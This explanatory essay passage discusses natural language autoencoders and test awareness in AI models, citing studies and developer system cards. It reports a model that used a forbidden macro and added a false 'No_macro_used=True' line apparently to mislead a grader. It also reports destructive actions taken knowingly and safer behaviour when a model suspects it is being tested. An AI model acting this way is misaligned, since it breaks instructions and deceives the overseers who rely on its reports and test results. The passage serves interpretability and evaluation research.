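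Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. The reader, a language model, ranked a true account of a conversation against fluent false versions with one or two details changed. Its score was scaled so that 0% matched its ranking with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. With NLA descriptions, the reader scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an account belonged to, but seldom good enough to show which details were correct.

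A reader with the transcript can answer these questions without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. Running the model again without the hint supplied the ground truth. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. The two models were small, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, so Anthropic's NLAs for larger models might do better. Still, an auditor also can't learn from the transcript whether a model suspects it is being tested.

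### Test awareness in later system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring unspoken test awareness, suppressing it, and finding unspoken awareness of graders during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example of unspoken grader awareness. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. NLA descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone can check that the line was false, but we can only infer why the model added it.

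Later models produced similar evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs pointed to reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading, which the model doesn't always express. It also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions while its activations indicate that it knows they are transgressive. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 openly expressed test awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

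All of these reports come from one company, which studied related models with related tools, so they are not independent confirmations. In the NLA study, Claude models wrote the summaries that the verbaliser first learned from and made the test prompts more realistic. If Claude models tend to describe any contrived prompt as a test, that tendency could affect several stages of the study. A study by an outside team using a different kind of tool would provide better evidence than another card.

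Evidence that test awareness affects behaviour would also help. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing representations of it made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, in which case its test results are too optimistic. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in real use.

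As thezvi remarks, it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. Researchers could suppress the same representations while the model answers copies of real requests for harmful help. The model should become more compliant there too if the suspicion is part of how it recognises misuse, but should change little if the suspicion arises only in tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little test awareness in real traffic, even though their sample included conversations flagged as harmful. This slightly favours the explanation that the tests make the model look safer than it is.
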